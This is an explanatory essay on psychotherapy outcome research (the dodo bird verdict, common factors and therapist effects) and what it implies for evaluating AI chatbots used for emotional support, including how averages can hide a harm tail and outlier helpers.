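# What research on therapist differences and common factors implies for judging conversational AI helpers

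## The argument that the helper hardly matters

Psychotherapy is the treatment of psychological problems through conversation, usually in regular meetings between a client and a trained therapist. Among its many schools, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, while psychodynamic therapy works on conflicts that the client may not be aware of. Decades of research comparing the established schools have found little difference in their average results. Research comparing individual therapists has found that the therapist accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how clients fare.

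Those findings come from humans helping humans, but many people now take their troubles to conversational AI. One could argue that if it matters little which therapy or therapist a person gets, perhaps it also matters little whether the helper is a person.

### Kinds of AI helper

"AI helper" means any conversational AI system that people use for emotional or psychological support, whatever its makers built it for. There are roughly three kinds.

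Purpose-built therapy chatbots have the longest research record. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes two early examples, Woebot, which delivered CBT content to young adults in a randomised trial, and Wysa, which combined conversation with structured exercises. Both relied largely on scripts. Newer products, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot and the commercial app Ash, generate their replies with a language model. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of Ash, sets three minimum conditions for a purpose-built product. Developers must have trained the underlying model further on mental health concerns and added guardrails and tests specific to mental health before release. The training must also reward health improvement and clinical appropriateness, whether or not it also rewards use and user satisfaction.

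General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not designed to meet any of these conditions, yet people confide in them. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, read Reddit discussions to find out why. Users were drawn by constant availability, anonymity, the absence of judgement and the sense that they were not imposing on anybody. They don't have to decide to seek help, since a conversation can drift into emotional support from an everyday question or a writing task.

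Companions, such as Character.AI and Replika, are the third kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them as chatbots designed to engage emotionally with users, often by taking on intimate social roles. An American Psychological Association advisory instead classes companions as general-purpose chatbots, according to The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*. US regulators focus more on what the maker claims. According to slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, a chatbot whose makers say it can diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder must demonstrate safety and efficacy to get clearance. This requirement does not cover a chatbot for stress or "emotional wellbeing" that makes no medical claim.

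In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Only about half of US adults use chatbots at all, so that is around a fifth of users. Among all adults under 30, the share is one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Since 44% of adults use ChatGPT and a tenth or fewer use Character.AI, much of this support probably comes from systems that weren't designed to give it.

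### How researchers measure whether help works

Most studies rely on symptom questionnaires that clients fill in themselves. A standard one for depression is the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9). Clients report how often, over the past two weeks, they have had each of nine problems, such as low mood, poor sleep or trouble concentrating. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Clinicians commonly take 10 or more as a sign of likely depression. The ninth item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Because it contributes at most 3 points, a client's total can fall while the answer to that item gets worse.

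People tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved anyway, so a falling symptom score does not by itself show that the help worked. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning people to groups at random. The groups then start out alike on average, and a later difference between them can be attributed to the treatment. The conclusion also depends on what the comparison group receives. In the first randomised trial of Therabot, that group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows how the chatbot compares with no treatment but not how it compares with a therapist.

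To compare results across questionnaires, researchers convert them to an effect size, with the symbol d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose a trial ends with treated clients averaging 10 on the PHQ-9 and untreated clients 14, with a standard deviation of 5. Then d is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. By the usual convention, set out in Campbell's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025) pooled 1,029 studies with 85,952 patients, using g, a version of d corrected for small samples. The average benefit was 0.73 for depression, 1.25 for phobias and 0.34 for suicidal thoughts. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.73 means that the average treated person ends up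 better off than about 77% of the comparison group, and that many treated people end up worse off than the average untreated person.

"Variance explained" answers a different question, namely how much of the spread in outcomes goes together with some factor. Variance is the standard deviation squared. Picture a clinic with thirty therapists and fifty clients each. Part of the spread in outcomes lies between therapists, because one therapist's clients do better on average than another's. The rest lies among clients who share a therapist. The therapist effect is the first part as a share of the whole:

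therapist effect = variance between therapists ÷ (variance between therapists + variance among clients of the same therapist)

These percentages look smaller than the differences behind them because variance is measured in squared units. If therapists accounted for 4% of the variance, the standard deviation of their averages would be 0.2 (the square root of 0.04) in units of the overall standard deviation. Two therapists, one of them one such standard deviation above the mean and the other one below, would be 0.4 apart on the scale of d. For two groups of equal size, the variance explained is d² ÷ (d² + 4), so the 0.73 for depression means that therapy as a whole, relative to the comparison conditions in those trials, explains only about 12% of the variation in depression scores. A figure of a few per cent for the therapist should be compared with that 12%.

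### The argument in steps

With these measures in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Established psychotherapies give about equal average results, a claim that goes by the name of the dodo bird verdict.
2. The individual therapist explains only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.
3. What helps clients is mostly what all therapies share (the common factors), such as a trusting relationship, a credible explanation of the problem and hope of improvement. Specific ingredients, such as exposure to a feared situation, add little.
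4. A machine can supply the common factors.
5. So it matters little which helper a person talks to, human or AI.
6. So a helper's average result is enough to judge it by.

The full argument is a reconstruction from claims published separately, and most of the people who make those claims stop well before its last two steps.

A forerunner of this argument appeared in 1994, decades before modern chatbots. In *Who (or What) Can Do Psychotherapy*, Andrew Christensen and Neil Jacobson reported that paraprofessionals, helpers without full professional training, usually got results comparable to those of professional therapists. Self-help groups and self-administered materials also had positive effects. Christensen and Jacobson concluded that researchers should stop comparing professional therapies with one another and start comparing professional with nonprofessional help.

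The closest recent version of this argument is in Giotakos (2025), *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*. Giotakos argues that no therapy has proved clearly superior, that common factors are the main reason, and that AI applications already borrow them. These claims cover steps 1, 3 and 4. But Giotakos also recommends building more of the common factors into AI systems because this should make them work better. If so, AI helpers differ in how well they supply the common factors, which fits poorly with step 5.

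Step 4 has some experimental support. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, had 13 experts, most of them psychologists, and ChatGPT write replies to 18 short scenes from couple therapy. The researchers picked the best reply from each side and showed one or the other to 830 people. These readers rated each reply on five statements, one for each of five common factors, for a total between 5 and 35. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' 26.1. Readers could barely tell them apart, correctly identifying the therapists' replies 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51%. The ratings date from March 2024, and today's systems presumably write at least as well as ChatGPT did then.

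The gap in scores was much larger when replies were grouped by who readers thought had written them. Replies they credited to a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they credited to ChatGPT averaged 23.8. This could mean that a machine loses part of the benefit once people know it is a machine. It could equally mean that readers guessed "human" whenever they liked a reply, since they formed their own beliefs about who wrote it. In either case, these were survey respondents judging single replies to invented couples, not people receiving help themselves.

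The inference that helpers are interchangeable because their average results are similar is easiest to find in public discussion of the Therabot trial. Campbell reports that the trial's effect size for depression was about 0.85 at four weeks and 0.90 at eight. In MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, said that the effects "strongly mirror" those in the best trials of psychotherapy. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, reports that companies, media outlets and even some researchers took such results to mean that AI therapy might already be comparable to human therapy. Kabrel rejects this inference, partly because the trials are short and mostly involve people with mild to moderate problems. Therabot's makers do not endorse step 5 either. Campbell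 quotes Michael Heinz, Jacobson's colleague on the project, warning in 2025 that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

Some opponents of AI therapy accept something very like step 3 but draw the opposite conclusion. Augustin (2023), in *Can AI Replace Human Therapists?*, argues that successful treatment depends on empathic bonds between people and cannot be reduced to choosing the right technique, so a machine would fail to provide the relationship that treatment needs. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, develop this argument in more detail. They suggest that warm words may help a client less if the client knows that no one means them, and that a chatbot may lack the standing of a recognised health professional, which leads clients to expect improvement. They also don't assume step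 3, because they think the evidence doesn't settle the debate between common factors and specific ingredients. Supporters and opponents of AI therapy can therefore agree about therapy and still disagree at step 4, over whether the relationship works through what the helper says or through what the helper is.

Readers reach step 6 more from habit than from argument, because trials report averages and readers compare them. Getting from step 5 to step 6 also requires assuming that helpers with similar averages are similar in everything else that matters, including how often someone comes to serious harm.

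### Three meanings of "the helper"

The argument uses "helper" in three senses. In step 1 it means a method, such as CBT or psychodynamic therapy, with trained humans delivering both. In step 2 it means an individual therapist, compared with colleagues. The 5% describes the variation among the therapists researchers happened to study, nearly all of whom had some training and worked under some professional rules. Step 5 is about whether the helper is a human or a machine, but neither earlier comparison included a machine.

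Each meaning has a counterpart among AI helpers. A chatbot can follow CBT or no method at all. A particular system corresponds to the individual therapist, so choosing between Ash and ChatGPT is a bit like choosing between two therapists, except that the systems' makers had different aims and no licensing board set a common minimum standard for them. Someone who stops seeing a CBT therapist and talks to a general assistant instead has changed the method, the individual and the kind of helper. Evidence that one of these changes makes little difference does not necessarily apply to the other two. Kabrel asks for trials that randomly assign people to a human therapist or an AI helper, which would provide the most direct evidence on whether the kind of helper matters.

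### The harm tail and outlier helpers

Step 6 requires distinguishing the harm tail from outlier helpers. The harm tail is the small share of clients or users who end up seriously worse. An outlier helper is a therapist or AI system whose clients get worse unusually often, after allowing for case mix (the severity, age, employment and other features of the people who come for help).

Two helpers can have similar average outcomes even if one has many more clients who end up seriously worse. Suppose each helper has 1,000 clients, who either improve by 5 points on the PHQ-9 or worsen by 10. If 10 of the first helper's clients worsen and 40 of the second's do, the average improvement is 4.85 points for the first and 4.40 for the second. With a standard deviation of 5, that difference is a d of 0.09, less than half the usual threshold for a small effect, even though four times as many of the second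 helper's clients got seriously worse. These numbers are invented, and whether real helpers differ this way is an empirical question.

A harm tail can also exist without outliers. If every therapist in a country saw 5% of clients get seriously worse, many clients would be harmed, but no therapist would be unusually harmful. Some therapists would still look bad by chance. With 20 clients each and a true rate of 5% for everyone, about one therapist in thirteen would see three or more clients get seriously worse. Others would look bad because they take on the hardest cases.

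How to prevent harm depends on how it is spread across helpers. If it is spread evenly, switching helpers protects nobody, and it is more useful to identify clients at risk and notice early when they get worse. But if a few helpers account for much of the harm, finding them and keeping clients away from them would prevent a good part of it, even if the average client never noticed a difference.

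## Whether different therapies give different results

Step 1 of the argument is the claim that established therapies give about equal results on average. It is nicknamed the Dodo bird verdict, after the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who declares after a race that everybody has won and all must have prizes. After ninety years of dispute, the claim looks roughly right for depression but less certain for anxiety and trauma. It has only ever applied to therapies that met certain standards.

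### From Rosenzweig to network meta-analysis

The American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig put the Dodo's line at the head of a 1936 paper. According to Sanders's doctoral thesis on the debate, *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* (2026), Rosenzweig noticed that psychoanalysis, Christian Science and a forerunner of cognitive therapy could all point to successes although their theories contradicted one another. He had almost no outcome data, so he assumed for the sake of argument that they were equally successful, and reasoned that the cause was probably a common factor, such as the therapist's personality or a coherent account of the patient's troubles.

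In 1975 Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed the published comparisons of one therapy with another and counted how many found a statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to put down easily to chance. They found little evidence that any type of therapy was superior and called this the dodo bird verdict. But small studies often miss real differences. Sanders cites an estimate that studies in many areas of clinical psychology miss small effects four times in five, and even the largest effects one time in five. We would therefore expect many trials to find no significant difference whether therapies were equally effective or slightly unequal.

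Mary Smith and Gene Glass averaged the results of studies instead of counting them. Their 1977 paper, which Wampold (2013) calls "the singular event in this controversy", was one of the first meta-analyses in any field. For each study, they calculated the effect size between treated clients and a control group, then compared the average effect sizes for different types of therapy. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies* (Wampold, Mondin and colleagues, 1997), type of therapy accounted for about 10% of the variance in these effect sizes. The differences between therapies became negligible once Smith and Glass merged the types into broad classes and adjusted for differences between the studies.

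Merging therapies into broad classes affected the results considerably. The book-length version of 1980 put cognitive therapies in a "verbal" class with psychodynamic ones, although psychologists usually group them with behavioural therapies. When Andrews and Harvey reanalysed the studies of clinical populations in 1981, they included CBT among the behavioural therapies. That class had an effect size of 0.97 against control groups, compared with 0.74 for verbal therapies and 0.35 for a class that included client-centred counselling.

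Comparing therapies across separate studies has another weakness, since the studies may also differ in their clients, their questionnaires and the length of treatment. Wampold and colleagues therefore used only trials that compared two therapies head to head, from six journals between 1970 and 1995. Their main data set held 277 comparisons. Because neither therapy in a pair is the natural reference point, they gave each difference a plus or minus sign at random. That forces the average close to zero, so the information lies in the spread. If all the therapies are truly equal, the differences should scatter around zero only as widely as sampling error predicts. The test statistic is

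Q = the sum, over all comparisons, of d² ÷ the sampling variance of d

If only chance were at work, Q would be about 276. It was 241, so there was no sign of real differences. The variances in the paper imply that true differences of around 0.2 would have raised Q to about 430, which the test would almost certainly have detected. Differences of around 0.1 would have raised it only to about 315, which is on the border of significance, so the test could have missed them.

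Wampold and colleagues also averaged the absolute differences between therapies and got about 0.19, and no more than 0.21 in any version of the data. They treat this as an upper limit, because chance alone makes absolute differences positive. In a trial with 25 clients per therapy, two equally good therapies will differ by about 0.23 on average. Differences were no larger in newer trials or in trials of less similar therapies. Sanders objects that most of the comparisons set one form of CBT against another, which makes them a weak test of whether therapies differ.

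There is now far more evidence on depression. *Psychotherapies for depression* (2021), a study led by Pim Cuijpers, combined 331 randomised trials with a total of 34,285 patients in a network meta-analysis. This method adds indirect evidence to head-to-head trials. If two therapies have each been tested against usual care, the gap between their benefits gives some indication of how they compare. The study covered seven therapies, including CBT and psychodynamic therapy, plus non-directive supportive counselling, which offers empathy and discussion but no particular technique. Compared with usual care, the benefits ranged from 0.32 for supportive counselling to 0.81 for life-review therapy. The seven therapies did not differ significantly in how many patients' symptoms halved. Supportive counselling did worse than all of them, and the results were similar in the trials with a low risk of bias.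 The indirect evidence is weaker because, as Sanders notes, "usual care" varies between clinics and over time.

### Evidence that therapies differ

David Tolin's 2010 meta-analysis compared CBT with other bona fide therapies in head-to-head trials. By Sanders's account, CBT had an advantage of 0.22 in effect size at the end of treatment, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.09 to 0.35. Six months later the advantage was 0.47. CBT did better for depression and anxiety but not for the other conditions, and it did better than psychodynamic therapy but not interpersonal or supportive therapy. The lead investigators' preferences among therapies predicted the results, and unpublished trials that found no difference could have overturned most of them.

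Marcus and colleagues (2014) updated the random-sign test and got a different result. They separated the symptoms that a treatment targeted from secondary outcomes, whereas the 1997 analysis had averaged all measures in a trial. For targeted symptoms at the end of treatment, Q was 107, compared with 49 expected by chance. For secondary outcomes, they found no sign of differences. The average absolute difference in targeted symptoms was 0.29, but the groups had already differed by 0.09 before treatment, so they suggested that the true figure was nearer 0.20.

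That is almost exactly the ceiling from 1997. The two camps disagree less about the size of the differences than about whether differences of that size matter. Sanders's conversion suggests they can, since a d of 0.20 means that about one extra person does better for every nine who get the superior therapy. That is a modest consideration for one client choosing a therapist, but it could matter more to a national health service, which might treat hundreds of thousands of people.

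Larger differences appear in anxiety and trauma, where many treatments expose patients to a feared situation or memory. Siev and Chambless (2007) pooled five trials comparing CBT with relaxation for panic disorder and found that CBT did better by 0.34 on panic symptoms and 0.48 on panic-related thoughts. They found no significant difference in five similar trials for generalised anxiety. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), Bisson and colleagues (2013) found that trauma-focused CBT did better than a mixed group of other therapies by 0.60 on patients' own ratings.

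It isn't clear that exposure explains such gaps. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, describe a network meta-analysis of social anxiety in which CBT did better than psychodynamic therapy by 0.56, but exposure combined with social skills training did not differ significantly from psychodynamic therapy. For PTSD, *The relative efficacy of bona fide psychotherapies for post-traumatic stress disorder* reports that whether treatments look equal can depend on including or leaving out individual studies. It recommends a clear rule for inclusion, particularly for supportive and "present-centred" therapies.

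An average across all disorders can hide differences between therapies that exist only for particular disorders. Sanders borrows a comparison with drugs. Steroids and antipsychotics might do about equally well across all the conditions doctors prescribe them for, yet no doctor would treat schizophrenia with steroids.

### How analysts' choices shape the answer

Sanders counted 53 meta-analyses of head-to-head comparisons published between November 1997 and June 2025. About a third supported the dodo bird verdict, about 55% rejected it, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. This tally shares some of the weakness of Luborsky's, but it shows that experts with access to much the same literature reach opposite conclusions.

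Two reviews of short-term psychodynamic therapy show how this happens. In 1991 Svartberg and Stiles found it worse than CBT by 0.47 at the end of treatment. In 1995 Anderson and Lambert put the difference at 0.01. They had more trials and adjusted for differences between groups before treatment. They also argued that some of the earlier trials had tested inadequate forms of psychodynamic therapy. But one of their reasons for including a comparison therapy was that they expected it to produce similar results, which Sanders considers circular.

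Results also depend on which therapy is used for comparison. Goldberg and colleagues (2018) found that mindfulness treatments did better than other bona fide therapies, with an effect size of 0.23, but about as well as therapies that a professional body had recognised as evidence-based. In a 1990 review of depression treatments, Robinson and colleagues found that CBT's advantage over "general verbal" therapies disappeared once they adjusted for which therapy each study's researchers favoured.

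Sanders then ran several of these methods on one set of trials, which compared bona fide therapies head-to-head in adults with diagnosed disorders. Individual treatments differed by an average absolute g of 0.27, though part of that is due to chance, as it is in any absolute difference. Sorting the treatments into families explained little. One form of CBT differed from another by 0.24, while CBT differed from other families by 0.15. So treatments may well vary in quality, but a treatment's family seems a poor guide to how good it is. If the same is true of chatbots, a user learns very little from the label "CBT-based". Sanders rates the overall risk of bias in the underlying trials as high.

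### Why finding no difference does not show equality

A single trial can rarely settle whether two therapies are equal, because the differences are small and most trials have too few patients to detect them. Cuijpers and colleagues take an effect size of 0.24 as a rough threshold for a difference that matters to patients with depression. A trial would need 548 patients to detect it, but 46 trials comparing CBT with another therapy for depression averaged 52 patients, and the largest had 178. A trial with 52 patients can reliably detect only a difference of 0.79 or more. That is larger than the average benefit of psychotherapy for depression (0.73 in *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*), so a trial of this size could easily fail to distinguish a good therapy from a useless one.

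Pooling trials gives a more precise estimate, and the width of the confidence interval shows how precise it is. For anxiety disorders, Baardseth and colleagues (2013) estimated the advantage of CBT at 0.14, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.35. That interval includes both zero and Tolin's 0.22, so the result is compatible with either equal effects or an advantage for CBT, although some readers took it as support for the dodo bird verdict. The evidence for depression is more precise. *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches* estimated the difference between CBT and other therapies at −0.01 across 41 comparisons, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.08. An interval that narrow is evidence that the therapies are nearly equal, at least if the trials were sound. Many depression trials are not, and Cuijpers and colleagues rated only 22% of 289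 as having a low risk of bias.

An average near zero could also come from trials that disagree, some favouring one therapy and some the other. Meta-analysts call this heterogeneity and usually report it as I², the share of the variation between trial results that goes beyond chance. By convention, 25% is low, 50% moderate and 75% high. If all therapies were equal, I² should be low. In 16 trials of CBT against supportive therapy for depression, it was 27%, but the interval ran from 0% to 59%, which is too wide to show whether the trials agree. In 11 trials comparing CBT with eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a PTSD treatment that combines recalling the trauma with guided eye movements, I² was 75%, and EMDR was ahead by 0.43 on average.

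### Which therapies the verdict covers

The word "bona fide" limits the verdict a good deal. Wampold and colleagues introduced the requirement because researchers sometimes test a favoured therapy against a weak imitation that nobody expects to work. To qualify, a treatment needed a therapist with at least a master's degree who met the patient, developed a relationship and tailored the treatment. It had to address a problem that people might reasonably take to a psychotherapist. It also had to meet two of four further conditions:

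- a citation of an established approach
- a description that referred to psychological processes
- a manual that guided the treatment
- named active ingredients, with sources for them

These rules make the comparison fairer, but they also exclude the treatments most likely to do badly. The 1997 paper cites estimates of about 250 types of therapy and 300 disorders, which is more combinations than trials will ever test, and it warns against extending the result to therapies that researchers had not studied. According to the paper, the findings suggest that the treatments' efficacy is comparable, "not that the treatments are interchangeable".

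No AI helper could have been included in this comparison, because the definition requires a human therapist. It also expressly excludes recorded instructions and protocols that run the same way whatever the patient does, which partly describes the early scripted chatbots. General assistants can tailor their replies, but most conversations with them follow no manual or established approach. A different definition could include some AI helpers, but researchers would still need to run the trials.

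### Two explanations for similar results

If bona fide therapies do have nearly equal average effects, Bruce Wampold's contextual model would explain this by what they share. As Cuijpers and colleagues describe the model, the client and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways. The relationship connects the client to a caring, empathic person, which may be healing in itself. The therapist's explanation of the problem and what to do about it gives the client hope. And the therapy's specific tasks lead the client to do something healthy, such as mending a friendship or thinking less harshly.

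Specific ingredients therefore matter in this model because they raise expectations and prompt useful action, although they don't repair a particular fault in the client. A sympathetic listener who offered no explanation or tasks would lack much of what therapy needs under this model. This may be why supportive counselling did worse in the depression network, though researchers often include it only as a comparison and may put less effort into it.

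The rival view compares therapy to medicine. According to *Where are the specific ingredients*, its advocates attribute a treatment's efficacy to the ingredients set out in its manual. Exposure is supposed to reduce fear directly, and cognitive therapy to correct the thoughts that sustain depression. Similar average results don't refute this view, because different ingredients could produce equal results by different routes. Depression affects thinking, behaviour and relationships, and an improvement in any of them may spread to the others. Unequal averages wouldn't refute the contextual model either, because some therapies might deliver the common factors better than others.

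### Why nobody knows which factors cause improvement

The best-known percentages for how much each factor contributes to clients' improvement come from a pie chart that Michael Lambert published in 1992. He attributed 40% of improvement to events outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to expectations or placebo effects, and 15% to specific techniques. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that these were rough estimates based on impressions of the literature and had no empirical support.

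A split such as 40% for common factors and 1% for technique combines numbers that measure different things. The figure of about 1% can come from converting a difference of 0.2 between therapies into variance explained. It measures how much outcomes depend on which of two therapies a client gets, so it would be zero if both worked equally well, even if they worked entirely through their own techniques.

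Estimates of how much common factors matter usually come from correlations. For example, clients with a stronger alliance tend to improve more. A correlation can arise because the factor helps, because improvement strengthens the factor, or because something else affects both. A factor can also matter without producing a correlation. If every therapist gave every client an equally credible explanation, explanations would account for none of the variation in outcomes, even if clients needed them.

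Component studies test this more directly. Researchers randomly assign clients to a full therapy or to the same therapy with one part removed, or they add a part to an existing therapy. The first meta-analysis, of 27 such studies, found no significant effect of the components. A later one, of 66 studies, found no effect from removing a part but a small benefit from adding one. In a third, on depression, the full treatments did better than the reduced ones, with an effect size of 0.21. Cuijpers and colleagues consider this inconclusive. With one exception, no study in the depression analysis had more than 19% of the participants it needed, and only one of the 16 had a low risk of bias. The exception, which added training in emotion regulation to CBT, found a benefit. Averaging across different components can also hide the effect of one that matters among several that don't.

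Even a clear result would show only that a component helps. To explain how it helps, researchers need to identify what changes in the client. CBT, for example, is supposed to work by reducing distorted thinking. Cristea and colleagues (2015) pooled 26 studies and found that distorted thinking lessened as depression improved, but on most measures it lessened about as much with other therapies and with antidepressants. All these treatments may work by changing thoughts, or distorted thinking may just be another symptom that fades as people recover.

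Cuijpers and colleagues count a factor as a cause of improvement only if it changes before the symptoms do, more of it brings more improvement, and no third variable explains both. They also ask for supporting experiments and a plausible theory. They conclude that no common or specific factor yet meets these standards, so it remains unknown whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both.

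### What follows for steps 1 and 3

Step 1 holds in a narrower form. Among bona fide therapies delivered by trained people, most average differences are around 0.2 or smaller, though some are larger for anxiety and trauma. The comparisons provide no estimate for untested treatments or unvetted helpers, and the poor results of supportive counselling are a reason not to assume that these work well.

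Step 3 goes beyond the evidence. Common factors may produce most of therapy's benefit, but equal average results across therapies don't show that they do. An AI helper that copies a therapist's warmth may therefore be copying the part that matters, or only one part of what a client needs.

Therapies with equal average results may still work differently for different clients. I² doesn't measure this, because it describes how much results vary between trials. In one trial in the 1997 analysis, depressed people who were caring for a relative received either CBT or psychodynamic therapy. CBT worked better for long-term carers and psychodynamic therapy for more recent ones, differences that could cancel out in the overall average. Therapies can also differ on outcomes that symptom scores don't measure. Linardon and colleagues (2019) found that about 18% of clients dropped out of interpersonal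 therapy, compared with about 25% in the comparison therapies. Four years after a trial of two marital therapies, 3% of the couples in one group had divorced, compared with 38% in the other.

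## How much outcomes differ between therapists

Two therapists can get very different results with the same method, and this can distort comparisons between methods. *Patterns of therapist variability* (Saxon and Barkham, 2012) describes a trial whose first report, in 1987, found CBT better for depression than a psychodynamic-interpersonal therapy. Two years later, the trial's researchers traced the difference to a single therapist who had got relatively poor results with the psychodynamic-interpersonal therapy.

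Step 2 of the argument is that the individual therapist explains only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The 5% figure is fairly accurate as an average for ordinary face-to-face therapy. The word "only" is less justified, because 5% of the variance allows for large differences between the best and worst therapists, and the percentage rises when clients are severely unwell.

### Estimating the therapist effect

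The therapist effect is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between therapists. Statisticians call this share an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) because it is also the expected correlation between the outcomes of two clients who share a therapist. It ranges from 0, where those two clients' outcomes are no more alike than any other two clients', to 1, where all of a therapist's clients have the same outcome. An ICC of 0.05 is a therapist effect of 5%.

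The variance of therapists' average results overstates how much therapists differ, because those averages also vary by chance. If equally good therapists each saw 50 clients, the variance of their averages would be 1/50 of the variance in client outcomes, which could be mistaken for a therapist effect of 2%. The averages also differ because therapists see different kinds of clients. Researchers handle both problems with a multilevel model, a regression that treats clients as grouped under therapists.

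Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, fitted such a model to records from a National Health Service (NHS) therapy service in one UK city. The records covered 4,034 clients and 61 therapists, each with at least 20 clients. The outcome was the fall in a client's PHQ-9 score between the first and last session.

They began with an ordinary regression that predicted each client's improvement from case mix. Clients with higher depression scores at the start improved more, partly because they had further to fall. Unemployed, non-white and more anxious clients improved less. The researchers then added a term for each therapist:

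improvement of client i with therapist j = average improvement + case-mix adjustment for client i + u(j) + e(ij)

Here u(j) is how much better or worse therapist j's clients do than their case mix would predict, and e(ij) is whatever remains peculiar to the client. The model assumes that the u terms follow a bell curve centred on zero. The software then looks for the width of that curve that best fits the data, given how much the averages would scatter by luck. In this service the variance of u came out at 2.117 and that of e at 34.641, so the therapist effect was

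2.117 ÷ (2.117 + 34.641) = 0.058, or 5.8%

The same model estimates u for each therapist, with a confidence interval. Eight therapists were clearly above average and ten clearly below. The intervals for the other 43 included zero, so those therapists were not statistically distinguishable from the average therapist.

Adjusting for case mix can change which therapists appear to be below average. Saxon and Barkham used an earlier and larger NHS data set, with 10,786 clients and 119 therapists, and their model rated 19 therapists below average. Eight of those 19 were not among the 19 with the lowest recovery rates. Eight other therapists with very low recovery rates were average once the model allowed for how unwell their clients were and how many were at risk of harming themselves or others. Analysts can adjust only for what the service recorded, and neither data set included formal diagnoses.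 Most clients in the larger data set went to the next available therapist, which reduces this problem.

### Results from trials, clinics and online programmes

The 5% figure comes from a 2013 review by Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel. They averaged 46 studies with 1,218 therapists and 14,519 clients, and got about 3% in trials and 7% in routine care. One would expect the lower figure in trials, since therapists there are selected, supervised and held to a manual.

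*A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) covered 20 studies from the following years. The average therapist effect was again 5%, but estimates ranged from 0.2% to 29%. This time the effect was larger in trials (8% or more) than in routine care, though there were only three trials. The 29% came from a trial in which ten therapists treated pregnant women who used drugs. When the analysts left out one of the ten, the effect disappeared. A large therapist effect can therefore come from one outlier in a group of therapists whose outcomes are otherwise similar.

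The setting also seems to matter. The average was about 3% in university counselling centres, 5% in primary care and 13% in specialist services, though the last figure comes from only two small studies.

Therapists' outcomes differ much less when most of the treatment is prepared in advance. In internet-delivered CBT, clients work through set lessons while a therapist supports them. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,145 clients and 44 therapists in routine care. Differences between therapists explained 1.5% of the variance in how much clients' anxiety changed and 1.4% for depression.

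Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2026), in *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention*, found an even smaller therapist effect on symptom change, between 0.2% and 0.7%. They used data from three trials of one German programme for depression, in which therapists sent written feedback after each module by adapting prepared blocks of text. If two of these therapists, picked at random, treated identical clients, the median difference in outcome would be between 0.12 and 0.28 points on the PHQ-9. The same calculation for the NHS service with 61 therapists gives about 1.4 points.

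Heinrich and colleagues describe their therapists as "largely interchangeable", which is close to the claim in step 5 about helpers in general. But these therapists worked from one manual at one university, and a supervisor checked their first messages for every module. The trials also excluded people with elevated suicidality. AI helpers from different makers share neither a manual nor a supervisor, so this finding is no reason to expect them to be interchangeable.

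Johns and colleagues point out that a small therapist effect means only that therapists' results are similar, whether good or bad. If every therapist in a clinic were equally ineffective, the therapist effect would be zero.

### The trouble with small samples

*The Role of Practitioner Resilience and Mindfulness in Effective Practice* reports that some researchers think therapist effects are largely an artefact of method. They have reason to be suspicious, because two teams got different results from the same sample. *Reliability of Therapist Effects in Practice-Based Psychotherapy Research* (Schiefele, Lutz and colleagues, 2016) describes their analyses of a well-known American depression trial in which 17 therapists treated 4 to 11 clients each. One team found no variance between therapists, and the other found about 8%.

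The median study behind the 2013 average had 9 therapists with 7.6 clients each. With so few clients per therapist, chance alone produces variance in therapists' average outcomes equal to about 13% of the variance in client outcomes, more than twice the 5% therapist effect that researchers are trying to detect. A multilevel model accounts for this chance variation, but nine therapists are too few to estimate the remaining differences precisely.

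Even a fairly large trial can leave it unclear how much outcomes differ between therapists. Petter, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) studied 79 therapists in *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites*, but each therapist had only about three clients. The estimated therapist effect was 1.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.0% to 8.1%, so therapists might not have differed at all or might have differed more than usual.

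Small samples probably also raise the average published estimate. A variance cannot be negative, so an estimate can be too high by more than it can be too low, and studies with striking results may be more likely to be published. Among the studies Johns and colleagues reviewed, those with more therapists tended to report smaller estimates (a rank correlation of −0.67).

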